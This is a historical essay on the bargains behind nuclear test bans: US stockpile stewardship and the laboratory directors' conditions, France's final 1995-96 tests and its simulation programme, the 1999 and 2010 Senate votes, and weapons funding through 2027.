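Some of the conditions the directors set are well documented. Hecker made his endorsement depend on the safeguards, which included strong laboratories. He also told Kyl that the whole approach would collapse if "zero yield" ruled out subcritical experiments and laser fusion, and said, "We could not live with that." The administration met this condition by allowing both.

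Critics of the National Ignition Facility later charged more specifically that Livermore had demanded the laser in return for accepting the ban. The dates make a simple trade in August 1995 unlikely. O'Leary had already endorsed the laser's preliminary design, and the Energy Department had included the project in its budget request that February, six months before the zero-yield decision. In his letter to Kyl, Tarter listed the laser among the advances that would help Livermore do without tests. This shows that he considered it useful, or wanted Kyl to, but not that he would have opposed the ban without it.

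The laser gave Livermore a reason to accept the ban, whether or not anyone made a deal. O'Leary's department justified the laser as a critical tool in the absence of underground testing, so a director who insisted on testing would have weakened the case for his laboratory's largest project.

After Clinton made his decision, Reis used the ban to argue for money. According to Hecker, Reis argued that politicians who wanted both a test ban and reliable bombs would have to pay for them. He took Hecker to Congress and the White House budget office. Funding was in practice a condition, but the directors had already endorsed the ban.

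Supporters of testing accused Hecker of selling out. He answered that only three people could tell the president the weapons needed testing, and that he would have said so if he had believed it. Some of his colleagues had doubts about how the government had put the question. Robinson (1999), in *Statement of C. Paul Robinson*, told senators that officials had instructed the laboratory directors to consider only the case of no testing. Robinson, by then the director of Sandia, said that calling stewardship the best way to maintain weapons without tests was therefore close to a tautology.

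The laboratory directors had much less to lose in 1995 than Harold Agnew and Roger Batzel had in 1978, when they were defending an active test programme. By 1995 the laboratories had gone three years without a test, the armed services were not asking for new warheads, and a return to regular testing was unlikely. Hecker had to choose between a generously funded substitute for testing and, at best, an occasional test.

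Hecker preferred stockpile stewardship to occasional tests of old warheads. He feared that a laboratory limited to such tests would become the "Jiffy Lube" of nuclear weapons, after the American chain of oil-change garages, and would lose the scientists it needed when something went badly wrong. In 1997 he reported that the excitement had returned and that some of the best people at Los Alamos were joining the weapons programme. More money and interesting work seem to have revived the laboratory, though Hecker still said that testing was the most effective way to keep the weapons reliable.

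### Did the programme preserve weapons design?

Veiluva and colleagues wrote for Greenpeace and the Western States Legal Foundation, a disarmament group. They argued that countries had wanted a test ban to stop the development of new nuclear weapons, and that the United States was spending billions to get around it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges its members to pursue disarmament in good faith, but Veiluva and colleagues thought a government would be less willing to give up its weapons after investing so much in new weapons laboratories.

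They could cite government documents in support. An Energy Department budget paper had called laboratory experiments the best available way "to exercise and validate design judgment". The Pentagon's 1994 review of nuclear policy told the department to keep the ability to design, build and certify new warheads. In 1997 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, made a similar charge in *End Run*, a report based on newly declassified parts of the stewardship plan.

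Officials replied that they planned only minor changes to existing weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Report Criticizes Stockpile Stewardship Program* (1997) quotes Robert Bell, of Clinton's National Security Council staff, as saying in 1996 that the government was not looking for ways to build new types of weapon without testing. Bell accepted that the treaty would rule out new types.

The laboratory directors gave Kyl a more qualified answer. Hecker would not certify a new high-performance warhead without a test, though he might certify a heavier design with large margins. Tarter thought it unlikely that an entirely new warhead could meet existing standards. Robinson pointed out that the treaty did not forbid new designs, and that engineers could adapt many designs from past tests for new purposes, such as lower-yield weapons.

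Los Alamos had already done something similar in December 1996, when it gave interim certification to the B61-11, a version of an existing bomb that burrows into the ground before exploding. Its nuclear parts were unchanged, but they had to survive very different conditions. Hecker expected even the final certification to carry more uncertainty than one based on nuclear tests.

The critics were right that the programme would preserve design skills, since the government had ordered it to do so. Their suggestion that the laboratories could soon field advanced new designs without testing them was less convincing, because both design directors doubted it and had little reason to understate what their laboratories could do.

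According to Mosher, India refused to sign largely because the treaty let the existing nuclear powers continue vigorous research and did not commit them to disarm. Hecker suspected that India cared far more about China and Pakistan. Stewardship probably made American generals and laboratory directors more willing to accept the ban, but it gave India a reason, or at least a good excuse, to stay out, and the treaty cannot take effect without India.

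### Cheaper ways to maintain the stockpile

Some critics wanted a programme that would only maintain existing weapons. Mello (1996), of the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation, called this "curatorship". The government would keep the weapons reliable until it dismantled them, and would not alter their nuclear parts.

The CBO studied a similar option, which it called minimal stewardship. The department would cancel its new experimental facilities, apart from the X-ray machine under construction at Los Alamos. It would inspect warheads more closely and replace an old nuclear part whenever scientists could not tell if it was still good. This would save $3.3 billion from 1997 to 2010. Opponents said that scientists with fewer tools would be more likely to lose confidence in a weapon and ask for a test, and that the work would be too dull to attract talented people.

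Another option would keep most of the new facilities, including the big laser, but concentrate much of the work at one design laboratory and end testing preparations in Nevada. It would save $8.4 billion, but about $5.4 billion of that would come from making tritium in a commercial reactor instead of building an accelerator, a change unrelated to the laboratories. Merging much of the laboratories' work would save about $190 million a year, less than 5 per cent of the programme's budget.

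A third option would cut the active stockpile to about 1,000 long-range warheads and save $6.5 billion, nearly all of it by postponing a new source of tritium. Research costs would not fall, because scientists need the same knowledge to maintain 1,000 warheads as to maintain 3,500. The laboratories' budgets were therefore fairly safe from further arms reductions.

### Could stewardship replace testing?

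Supporters of testing thought the programme could not do all that was promised. James Schlesinger, who had pressed Carter for a shorter ban in 1978, told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs in October 1997 that stewardship could slow the decline of confidence in the weapons but not prevent it. He said that suppliers go out of business and environmental rules forbid old chemicals, so nobody could be certain that a replacement part would work like the original.

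Barker gave the example of the rocket motor for the Navy's Polaris missile. The Navy had stopped making the motor, and when it started again, the same specifications did not produce the same motor. Engineers had to redesign it and bring back retired staff, and they could test-fire the result.

Barker also objected to the order of events. In the late 1980s Congress had told the Energy Department to find ways to rely less on nuclear tests. The department planned to develop better computer models and experiments while testing continued, so that scientists could compare the two. The moratorium ended the tests before the new tools were finished. By the time the big laser was ready, he said, nobody would be able to check its experiments against a new nuclear test.

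Stewardship's defenders could not fully answer this objection. They could check their models against decades of old tests, but the warheads in those tests were newer. Tarter's best argument was that the laboratories remained confident in warheads with yields above 150 kilotons, even though the United States had not tested above that level since the 1970s. They had old data and understood the physics. He thought a complete ban would require the same approach on a larger scale.

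Officials differed on whether they had lost confidence in the weapons. Reis said he had as much as in 1993, or perhaps more. Hecker, who had to certify the weapons, said his confidence had fallen somewhat but was still high enough to do so. Barker told the senators that most of the expert groups Reis had consulted gave the programme a better than 50 per cent chance of success if Congress funded it in full.

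Senator Thad Cochran of Mississippi, who chaired the hearing, said that nearly all the laboratory and Energy Department officials his staff had interviewed would have preferred not to join the treaty until stewardship was more mature. Clinton had sent the treaty to the Senate the month before the hearing.

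## France's last tests and its simulation programme, 1995 to 1996

Congress had allowed the American laboratories some final tests, but Clinton decided against holding any. French weapon designers faced much the same problem in the same years, and their government let them test. In 1995 France ended a three-year halt and exploded six more devices. It then stopped testing permanently and closed its test site.

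### Mitterrand's halt

On 8 April 1992 Prime Minister Pierre Bérégovoy told parliament that President François Mitterrand was suspending French tests in the Pacific for that year. The Soviet Union had stopped testing six months earlier. Mitterrand wrote to the leaders of the other four recognised nuclear powers the same day, and warned President Bush that he might reverse the decision if no one followed. The letter appears in *30 years for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2026), an exhibition by CEA, France's atomic energy commission, whose military applications division designs the country's warheads.

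The division had been preparing for fewer tests through PALEN, a programme it started in 1991 whose name is a French acronym for preparing for a limit on nuclear tests. According to CEA's *Les 20 ans du programme Simulation* (2016), the complete halt was unexpected and the division had to rework its plans. In June 1995 the defence committee of the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, complained that Mitterrand had acted hastily, on the eve of a test series, when French simulation was still too primitive to replace testing. Its members had been asking for more tests since 1992. One of them, Jacques Golliet, wanted a "reference" series whose results scientists could use to calibrate their computer models.

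After the conservatives won the 1993 elections, Mitterrand had to govern with a conservative prime minister, Édouard Balladur. That July the government asked experts led by the chief of the defence staff to assess what the halt in testing meant for the arsenal, the defence ministry told the deputy Deprez (1993). Balladur's office told another deputy, Rochebloine, that France would resume testing only to catch up with the United States and Russia in simulation, and that any series would be short. In October Balladur said France would not accept a permanent ban as long as it considered tests indispensable to the technical credibility of its deterrent.

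Mitterrand disagreed. In May 1994 he told an audience of officers, officials and industrialists that France must use simulation, without new tests, to develop the weapons it would need around 2010. He said that if this was difficult, research was their job. France conducted no tests before he left office a year later.

### Chirac's decision

Jacques Chirac succeeded François Mitterrand as president in May 1995. The defence community was pressing him to resume testing, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *France's Finger on Button To Resume Nuclear Testing*. The Los Angeles Times' *France to Resume Nuclear Weapons Tests* (1995) reported that his military advisers strongly recommended it. On 13 June he announced eight tests, to begin in September and end by May 1996. The New York Times' *France Plans To Resume Testing Nuclear Weapons* quoted him as saying, "Unfortunately, we stopped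 a little too early." He said France would sign the test ban without reservations in the autumn of 1996, after the tests ended.

In its opinion on the defence budget that autumn, the same Sénat committee explained what the tests were for. One would complete the certification of the TN75, a warhead for the M45 missile on France's new submarines, because testing had halted before the warhead's final qualifying test.

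Other tests would validate what French designers called robust designs. French warheads last about twenty years, so France would eventually have to build replacements that it could not test, using slightly different materials and manufacturing methods. A robust design has enough margin to work despite such changes and despite gaps in scientists' understanding of the physics. This margin lowers performance, which officials cited as evidence that France was not seeking more advanced weapons.

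The largest part of the series would collect data for simulation. Designers would vary the conditions inside a device, measure the effects with many instruments, and later use the results to check their computer models. They had planned experiments of this kind for 1992.

The announcement came a month after the nuclear powers had promised the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to show "the utmost restraint" in testing. French officials argued that a short final series of at most eight tests met that promise. On 10 August, the day before Clinton announced the same position, they said that France would support a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small. The senator who wrote the autumn opinion expected this to soften foreign criticism of the tests. Supporting a complete ban was a real concession, because very small tests would have let French designers partly check their weapons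 after the treaty.

### The protests

The first explosion took place in September 1995 and the sixth on 27 January 1996. The last one yielded 120 kilotons, according to the CTBTO, the organisation that monitors the test ban. Two days later, Chirac announced the end of testing in a two-minute broadcast (Dejevsky, 1996, *France calls a halt to nuclear test programme*). France did not carry out the other two tests.

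Anger was strongest in Australia, New Zealand and Japan. Australians and New Zealanders asked why France did not test at home if the explosions were as harmless as it said. According to the Sénat opinion, France had no suitable area where the shocks would not threaten buildings within 30 or 40 kilometres. Campaigners organised a boycott of French goods, though the opinion claimed it had little success. In December 1995 a United Nations resolution called for an immediate end to testing. France exploded its fifth device on 27 December anyway, and Belgium, the Netherlands, Austria, Denmark, Sweden and Greece joined the criticism, as European Voice (1996) reported. Britain kept quiet amid rumours that it was sharing the data.

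Physicists at Orsay, near Paris, started a petition against the tests and raised money for newspaper advertisements, according to Times Higher Education's *French scientists condemn atom tests* (1995). In the French Senate, the Communist group objected that Chirac had not consulted parliament and that the country had more urgent social needs.

Disarmament campaigners feared that the tests would endanger the test ban treaty. The International Peace Research Association's *Letter to Monsieur Jacques Chirac* (1995) warned that they would make it harder to press China to stop testing and were encouraging the American weapons establishment to want its own tests. Green Left Weekly's *No nuclear testing!* (1995) reported fears that Britain and the United States might resume testing and postpone or weaken the ban. Neither country resumed testing, and the United Nations adopted a zero-yield treaty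 in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. The Moscow Times' *Can French Ride Test Storm?* had reported in June 1995 that diplomats thought Chirac would probably win his bet, and they were right.

France lost goodwill over the tests, especially in Europe, where Chirac hoped that the French deterrent might one day play a part in a common defence. Strategic analysts quoted in The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Test Costs Dwarfed Benefits* thought the political damage had almost certainly outweighed the military benefit. They said this within days of the last explosion, too early to know how long the resentment would last or how useful the data would be.

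### The simulation programme

In April 1996 France officially launched its Simulation programme, which grew out of PALEN. It is the French counterpart of American stockpile stewardship. The CEA put the public investment at about €7 billion over twenty years.

| Facility | Purpose | In service |
|---|---|---|
| Airix | X-rays materials as conventional explosives compress them | 1999 to 2012 |
| Tera 1, Tera 10 and Tera 100 | Computers that run the weapon models | 2001, 2005 and 2010 |
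| Epure | Took over the Airix machine; France and Britain are expanding it together | 2014 |
| Laser Mégajoule | Heats and compresses tiny targets to conditions found in a nuclear explosion | 2014 |
| Exa1 | Successor to the Tera computers | Installed 2021 to 2024 |

The computers improved fastest. By 2010 the programme had 20,000 times the computing power it had started with.

The laser took much longer to build and cost much more than planned. In 1995 officials expected it to have 240 beams, cost about 6 billion francs (€0.9 billion) and fire its first shots in 2003. Construction of the main laser only began in 2003, and the government later told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, that building it would take more than €3 billion of public money. In *Question écrite n° 44343*, the deputy Cornut-Gentille complained of major technical and budget difficulties and said that further delay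 put the deterrent's credibility at risk. The first experiments took place in October 2014, after designers had reduced the plan to 176 beams. According to *Le laser Megajoule* (2024), only 88 beams were working by July 2024, and they delivered up to 330 kilojoules. That was about a quarter of the energy planned for the full machine. The CEA nevertheless wrote in 2016 that the programme launched in 1996 had met its schedule, performance and cost targets perfectly, which is hard to reconcile with the 1995 plans.

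The programme also had to replace testing as a way of training weapon designers. The CEA calls this the main difficulty for a country that cannot test. In the past, a designer had to carry out several successful tests before vouching for a weapon. Now experienced designers train apprentices, who have to prove themselves in experiments with the laser and the X-ray machine.

The weapons division had begun planning for simulation in 1991, and the government announced the laser's site near Bordeaux in April 1995, before Chirac took office. These facilities were therefore not simply a reward for accepting the ban. But the ban made the programme essential, and so much harder to cut. The programme also had supporters outside the weapons division. French industry received 70 per cent of the money, and officials expected about 1,000 people to help build the laser. The weapons division's budget for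 deterrence as a whole was larger, and the division told the Assemblée nationale that the figure for 2020 would be €2.05 billion.

### Closing the test site

At the end of January 1996 France announced that it would dismantle its Pacific test centre. The centre included the test atolls of Moruroa and Fangataufa, a base on Hao and a supply base on Tahiti. Crews shipped reusable equipment to mainland France, and transferred, sold or destroyed the rest. They finished in August 1998. According to the CEA, no other nuclear-weapon state has dismantled all its test facilities.

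French Polynesia stood to lose the money and jobs that the tests had brought. Balladur's government had promised in 1993 to develop other work as the centre declined, and in June 1995 Charles Millon, the defence minister, spoke of money to help the local economy adjust.

In 1998 international experts reported that the radioactive material left at the two atolls would cause no detectable harm to health and that the atolls needed no clean-up. Their finding did not cover how France's 46 atmospheric tests in Polynesia had affected people at the time.

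France signed the treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature, and in 1998 France and Britain became the first nuclear-weapon states to ratify it. France also closed its test site, which the treaty did not require. The United States kept its Nevada site ready in case a serious fault appeared in a warhead. The senator who wrote the 1995 opinion had wanted France to keep the right to leave the treaty in a similar case. The treaty does allow withdrawal, but France would now have to build a new site before it could test.

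The tests were an unusually secure form of compensation for the French designers because later governments could not take them back. Promises were less secure, and American officials had let those in the 1963 safeguards slip. Other countries had to accept the risk that France would carry out its tests and then refuse to sign the test ban.

### Were the last tests necessary?

French officials could reasonably argue that they knew less than the Americans. France had carried out about 200 tests before 1995, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union. The Americans had also spent longer preparing for a halt.

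Some critics wanted France to get simulation techniques from the United States instead. Officials answered that the two countries used different warhead technology and that a French deterrent could not depend on American help. They were more open to cooperation on lasers, and in June 1994 the CEA had signed a ten-year agreement with the US Energy Department to develop the two countries' big lasers in parallel. Each country would still design its own laser and plan its own experiments. American help might have reduced the number of tests France needed, but French designers could hardly have used it to find out whether a new design would work.

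The robust designs were the strongest technical reason to test. The French tried to avoid the problem Drell and colleagues had raised about warheads rebuilt long after the last test by testing a design that could tolerate later changes. By 2016 the CEA had used simulation to design and certify new warheads for its aircraft and submarines. That fits the officials' argument, but the details are secret and nobody knows how well the designers would have done without the last tests.

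The other two purposes were weaker grounds for breaking the halt. The TN75 test was meant to finish a new weapon, and France would have wanted it with or without a ban. More data would help to check the computer models, but scientists ran the laser's first experiments eighteen years after the last explosion and could compare the results only with old records. Robert Barker had complained about much the same problem in the American programme.

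It is also unclear whether France needed all eight planned tests. Protest may have influenced Chirac's decision to stop after six, but the autumn opinion had already said that eight was a maximum and that there would probably be fewer.

Chirac had more political freedom than an American president. Millon told senators that a 1964 decree gave the president personal authority over such decisions, and Mitterrand had used it to stop testing without offering the weapons establishment anything in return. Chirac could probably have continued the halt in the same way, but he would have had to overrule his military advisers and many of his own supporters in parliament, and rely on designers who had said they were not ready. The tests were probably not politically necessary, but they made a permanent ban much easier for these people to accept.

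After Chirac announced the tests, they became harder to cancel. Claude Cheysson, a former Socialist foreign minister, argued in *Le Monde* that July that abandoning them would create doubt about the deterrent, because experts and the president had declared them necessary. His argument would have applied even if the experts had been wrong about the need for tests.

The Sénat opinion argued that France would have avoided its awkward position in 1995 if Mitterrand had prepared the halt in testing properly. A test series in 1992 would have caused less outrage, since the other Western nuclear powers were still testing. France could have used it to certify the TN75 and collect some of the data. But the designers had started PALEN only the year before and may not have had a robust design ready to test.

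## The Senate votes of 1999 and 2010, and laboratory funding since

When Clinton sent the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty to the Senate in September 1997, he seemed to have the support Kennedy had needed in 1963, because the laboratory directors and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had accepted a ban with safeguards. The Chiefs' chairman, General Henry Shelton, testified that they supported ratification "with the safeguards package", according to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate still rejected the treaty on 13 October 1999. Forty-eight senators voted for it, 19 fewer than it needed, while 51 voted against and one voted "present".

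### The rushed debate of 1999

Jesse Helms of North Carolina, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, called the treaty "scarcely more than a sham" as a way to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and for two years he refused to take it up. In the summer of 1999 he, Jon Kyl and other Republicans suspected that Democrats were about to press for a vote. They quietly collected pledges from the 34 senators they needed to block the treaty, and the Democrats did not notice. In late September the Democrats proposed a resolution calling for a vote by the end of March 2000. Trent Lott, the majority leader, offered them one in about a week. The Democrats got a few extra days and accepted, partly because they thought further delay might hurt the treaty as much as a defeat.

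Daryl Kimball, who had campaigned for the treaty, wrote the account of this debate in Bunn, Drell and colleagues' *White Paper on the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2000). He notes that the Foreign Relations Committee held one day of hearings, compared with eleven in 1963. Richard Lugar of Indiana, a Republican who usually supported arms control, complained that many senators knew little about the treaty. When the treaty was clearly going to fail, 62 senators, 24 of them Republicans, asked to postpone the vote. But the Senate had fixed the schedule by unanimous consent, and a few opponents refused to change it.

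More time might have helped, though most of those 24 Republicans would have had to vote for the treaty. The White House had also done little to persuade them. By 1998 it had the support of four former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs, but it did not follow up with sustained lobbying, and Clinton was busy with his impeachment and the war in Kosovo. The treaty's opponents had a letter from six former Republican defence secretaries, including James Schlesinger, who had also been Carter's energy secretary.

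### Why the safeguards won so few votes

The Democrats offered an amendment that made the six safeguards binding conditions of the Senate's consent. It also strengthened Safeguard F (1995), which committed a president only to be prepared to leave the treaty over a faulty warhead. Under the amendment, a president who decided testing was necessary to maintain confidence in the stockpile would have to withdraw and test.

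The Senate adopted the amendment by unanimous consent. Helms said he and his allies had no problem with the safeguards. Kyl, who managed the debate for the opponents, said they had accepted the safeguards because the list described "what is being done anyway" and would not make the treaty any better or worse.

Kyl had found a real weakness in the bargain. In 1963 the promises were only weeks old, and doubtful senators could feel that they were getting something for their votes. By 1999 Congress had been funding stockpile stewardship for years and was likely to continue whether or not the treaty passed. The safeguards had already helped persuade the Chiefs and the directors in 1995, which left little to offer undecided senators.

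Some opponents were unlikely to accept any package of safeguards. Kyl and Jeff Sessions of Alabama wanted the United States to be free to test new weapon designs, such as ones that could destroy deeply buried shelters. A safeguard that allowed such tests would have defeated the treaty's purpose.

Moderate Republicans looked easier to persuade. They included Lugar, Chuck Hagel of Nebraska and Pete Domenici of New Mexico, whose state is home to Los Alamos and Sandia. Domenici chaired the subcommittee that wrote the laboratories' budgets, so he had more reason than almost anyone to value a promise to fund them, but he voted against the treaty. The moderates mostly argued that stewardship was still unproven and that Congress might not fund it for long enough. Some opponents said Clinton should have negotiated a treaty lasting only ten years.

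### The laboratory directors' testimony

The three directors were now John Browne of Los Alamos, Bruce Tarter of Livermore and Paul Robinson of Sandia. On 7 October they told senators that some parts of the stewardship programme would not be in place until the middle of the next decade, and that its long-term funding was uncertain. According to Kimball, their testimony implied that nobody could guarantee that the programme would succeed.

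The next day they said in a joint statement that no one could ever guarantee the weapons would stay safe and reliable indefinitely without tests. But they were confident that "a fully supported and sustained" programme would let them maintain the deterrent.

Both sides could fairly quote the laboratory directors. Opponents cited the lack of a guarantee and argued that the country could not give up testing forever without one. Supporters cited the directors' confidence and pointed out that the United States could leave the treaty if a serious fault appeared. The directors had good reason to say both things, since they believed the programme could work and needed Congress to keep funding it. But a warning about money that would help a laboratory in a budget hearing gave senators in the treaty hearing a reason to vote no.

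Kimball blames the Energy Department and the laboratories for much of the confusion. They had presented stewardship as a replacement for testing, so senators assumed that the arsenal depended on every unfinished machine. Kyl called the National Ignition Facility, a large laser at Livermore, the "linchpin" of the programme and said it was late and over budget. Drell and colleagues had told the government in 1995 that it could already have high confidence in its existing warheads.

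Kimball wanted the treaty to pass, and his explanation suits a supporter because it makes the defeat look like a misunderstanding. Some of the opposition had a firmer basis than misunderstanding. *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and U.S. Nuclear Disarmament*, which Spring (1999) wrote for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reported that, as of 1987, a third of the weapons that had entered the stockpile had later needed tests to resolve problems, and that testing had revealed the problem in three quarters of those cases.

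Spring did not believe the promise to withdraw either. The United States had kept to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences even after the Soviet Union admitted breaking it and then ceased to exist. He argued that if no president would leave that treaty, none would leave the test ban. George W. Bush did leave the 1972 treaty, in 2002. But Bush had long wanted missile defences, and it would be much harder for a president to leave the test ban by announcing that an important American warhead might not work.

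### New START and the ten-year budget plan

The next bargain concerned New START, which Barack Obama signed with Russia in April 2010. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and did not cover nuclear testing. The laboratories would lose none of their work, and might gain some, because a fault in one warhead type would matter more in a smaller arsenal.

Republican senators nevertheless asked for laboratory money, this time before the treaty was finished. In December 2009 all 40 of them, with the independent Joseph Lieberman, wrote to Obama that they would not support further reductions without a programme to modernise the weapons and the facilities that made them. The 41 signatories were more than enough to block a treaty. Kyl became their chief negotiator. He, Sessions and Domenici had already written to Bush in 2008 with proposals to halt what they saw as the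 decline of the deterrent.

Congress had required the president to submit a ten-year spending plan with the treaty. In May 2010, Obama proposed spending about $80 billion on warheads, laboratories and factories. Kyl thought this was too little. In November, with the vote approaching, the administration added $4.1 billion over the first five years and raised the ten-year total to more than $85 billion.

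On 1 December the directors of all three laboratories wrote to Lugar and to John Kerry, who now chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. They said they were very pleased with the revised plan and believed it would let them maintain the stockpile under the treaty's limits with acceptable risk. In 1999 the laboratory directors had warned that future funding was uncertain, but the revised plan gave a figure for each year.

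The Senate approved New START on 22 December by 71 votes to 26, with 65 needed and 13 Republicans in favour. Lugar and Thad Cochran of Mississippi, who had both voted against the test ban, voted for it. Both senators from Tennessee, where the government makes uranium parts for warheads, also voted for it after Obama promised in writing to seek the money. Kyl voted no. He had secured a larger budget, but he also objected to the treaty itself and to voting on it so soon after an election.

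The money probably won some of those votes, though it is hard to say whether the treaty would have failed without them. The bargain was also easier than any a president had faced over testing, because nobody had to persuade the laboratories to give anything up.

The Senate also improved on the safeguards of 1963 and 1995, which had set no funding amount that anyone could check and no penalty for falling short. If Congress provided less than the ten-year plan called for, the Senate's resolution required the president to report within 60 days on how to make up the shortfall, how the shortfall would affect the weapons, and whether the United States should stay in the treaty.

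### How much money did Congress provide?

From fiscal 1996 to 2008, Congress appropriated $68.9 billion for weapons activities, the budget account that includes stewardship. This averaged about $5.3 billion a year, unadjusted for inflation, compared with the $4 billion to $4.5 billion that Clinton's officials had planned. The Congressional Research Service found that Congress gave an average of 1.9 per cent more than presidents requested, and that the account grew by an average of 5.2 per cent a year from 1997.

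So Congress more than kept the promise as Clinton's officials had stated it. But the account also pays for factories and guards, and the three laboratories received roughly half of it in 2008, or $3.3 billion. Comparing the funding with presidents' requests also cannot show whether those requests were large enough.

Many of the people involved thought laboratory funding was too low. Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, spoke of "a serious brain drain" among veteran weapon designers and technicians. Michael Anastasio, the director of Los Alamos, said that tight budgets and rising environmental and other costs put the basic premise of stewardship at risk. George Miller of Livermore said that cuts in computing funds were eroding his laboratory's ability to improve its weapon models. A physicist who advised both laboratories complained that lack of money had crippled research on boosting,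 the process central to the 1995 argument over small tests. A congressional commission also found the funding for the safeguards inadequate.

Laboratory directors seldom tell Congress that they have enough money, so their complaints are weak evidence by themselves. Some critics thought the laboratories had spent too much on buildings and could ease their staff shortages by moving a small share of that money into hiring. But the detection safeguard had clearly suffered. One of the main types of instrument in a global network of 152 seismic stations had been out of production for ten years, and failures of another type had tripled.

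The weapons themselves are better evidence. By 2009 the secretaries of energy and defense had reported to the president thirteen times that the stockpile was safe and reliable without tests. Engineers rebuilding the W76, the most numerous American warhead, had to restore the process for making one of its materials, code-named Fogbank. Where they did not fully understand the original factory's methods, they copied them as exactly as possible. Robert Barker had warned about this kind of trouble in 1997, with his story of the Polaris motor. The engineers restored the process with considerable effort, and the Navy's Barry Hannah, who oversaw the project, was confident in the result.

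For fiscal 2012, the first full budget after the vote, Congress appropriated about $7.2 billion for weapons activities, about $400 million less than the New START plan called for. A few months later, the administration postponed a large plutonium building at Los Alamos, one of the plan's main projects. But by 2016 weapons funding had reached $8.8 billion, close to the planned $8.9 billion, according to Congressional Research Service figures.

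Since then it has grown much faster than anyone promised in 2010.

| Fiscal year | Weapons activities |
|---|---|
| 1996–2008, yearly average | $5.3 billion appropriated |
| 2016 | $8.8 billion appropriated |
| 2017 | $9.2 billion requested |
| 2026 | $20.4 billion appropriated, plus $3.9 billion from a separate law |
| 2027 | $27.4 billion requested |

The annual defence act for 2026 authorised nearly $26 billion for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that has run the weapons programme since 2000. Just over $21 billion of that was for weapons activities, as ExchangeMonitor's *Trump signs NDAA that authorizes $26 billion in NNSA funding* (2025) reported. An authorisation only sets a ceiling, and the money itself came in an appropriations act that Donald Trump signed on 23 January 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing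 American Strength* (2026). That act gave the NNSA $25.4 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

The separate $3.9 billion came from Trump's tax and spending law of 2025. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) described it as part of the $20.4 billion, but the Department of Energy calculated that its 2027 request for the NNSA was 29 per cent above the regular 2026 budget and 12 per cent above the 2026 total including the extra money. Those percentages are consistent only if the $3.9 billion was in addition to the $20.4 billion.

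Congress may not agree to all of the 2027 request. The armed services committees of both houses approved bills that would authorise roughly the full $32.8 billion for the NNSA, but the House Appropriations Committee's bill would provide $27.1 billion, as the Congressional Research Service reported. The $22.1 billion that bill includes for weapons activities, according to a summary by the committee's Democrats, is still more than the regular 2026 amount.

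Much of the growth has little to do with the absence of testing. The NNSA is rebuilding factories, learning to make plutonium pits in quantity again, and designing new warheads for new missiles. Kyl and his colleagues have got far more modernisation than they asked for. A critic of the original bargain would say the money now supports the arms development a test ban was supposed to discourage, as Veiluva and colleagues predicted in 1995.

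### Trump's instruction to test

At the end of October 2025 Trump announced that he had told the Department of War, his name for the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Some people thought he wanted nuclear explosions, and others thought he meant missile flights. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, an arms control podcast, that the Energy Department tests nuclear weapons, not the Defense Department, and that it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. They found that later statements by the vice president and the secretary of defense did not make Trump's meaning clear.

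Chris Wright, the energy secretary, was clearer when he told Fox News on 2 November that the tests under discussion were system tests with "noncritical explosions", which would check a weapon's other parts without setting off a nuclear explosion. In an interview broadcast the same day, Trump said that Russia and China were testing secretly and that the United States would test too.

The weapons programme had not asked for a return to nuclear testing. At his confirmation hearing in April 2025, Brandon Williams, Trump's nominee to run the NNSA, told senators that he would not advise any test that produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. He said that data from past tests gave the laboratories their scientific basis for judging the stockpile. Pressure to test came from outside the programme, including from Robert O'Brien, Trump's former national security adviser, who had argued in 2024 that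 the country must test new weapons in the real world to be sure of them.

Testing would also take time. In 2002 the Bush administration planned to shorten the two to three years that the Nevada site needed to prepare a test, but an NNSA plan published in 2017 gave about the same range for a test with full instruments. The agency thought it could carry out a simple explosion in six to ten months if the government waived some of the usual rules, but a test to develop a new type of weapon would take about five years. An explosion within months could send a political message, but designers would learn much less from it, as the laboratories had found in September 1961.

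In February 2026 American officials accused China of carrying out a small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. They said China had muffled the shock by testing in a large cavern, as American scientists had done in Mississippi in 1966. Kimball, who now directs the Arms Control Association, says the available seismic data are inconclusive. Because the treaty is not in force, no country can demand an inspection under it.

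The United States has been working on the detection problem. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to study the signals that a muffled test gives off. Researchers recorded ground motion, low-frequency sound and electromagnetic signals, and released tracers so they could sample the escaping gases. They will use the data to check their models and improve the software that distinguishes explosions from other events, according to the NNSA (2026).

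Better detection makes a ban easier to defend, but it may also give more evidence to officials who want to test in response. In October 2026 the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to visits to each other's nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). Jill Hruby, a former head of the NNSA, had made a similar proposal in 2023, under which American, Russian and Chinese observers would bring radiation detectors to each other's subcritical experiments to confirm that no chain reaction had taken place.

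As of October 2026, the United States had not carried out an explosive nuclear test since September 1992. In *The CTBT at 30*, a September 2026 talk published by the Arms Control Association, Kimball said that the administration had taken no active steps towards a test that year, though he believed the White House was still exploring its options. The 2027 budget request had no line for nuclear testing. In a second talk published by the association, on 9 October, Kimball said that Trump would face substantial opposition from Congress and the public if he tried to resume testing.

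### Did the money prevent a return to testing?

The United States stopped testing before the laboratory funding tied to the test ban began. Congress halted tests in 1992 because the Cold War was over, and the first President Bush had already decided not to test new designs. When Clinton extended the halt in 1993, he said the weapons were safe and reliable. He acknowledged that more tests would have some advantages, but decided against them because they would encourage other countries to test and undercut American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

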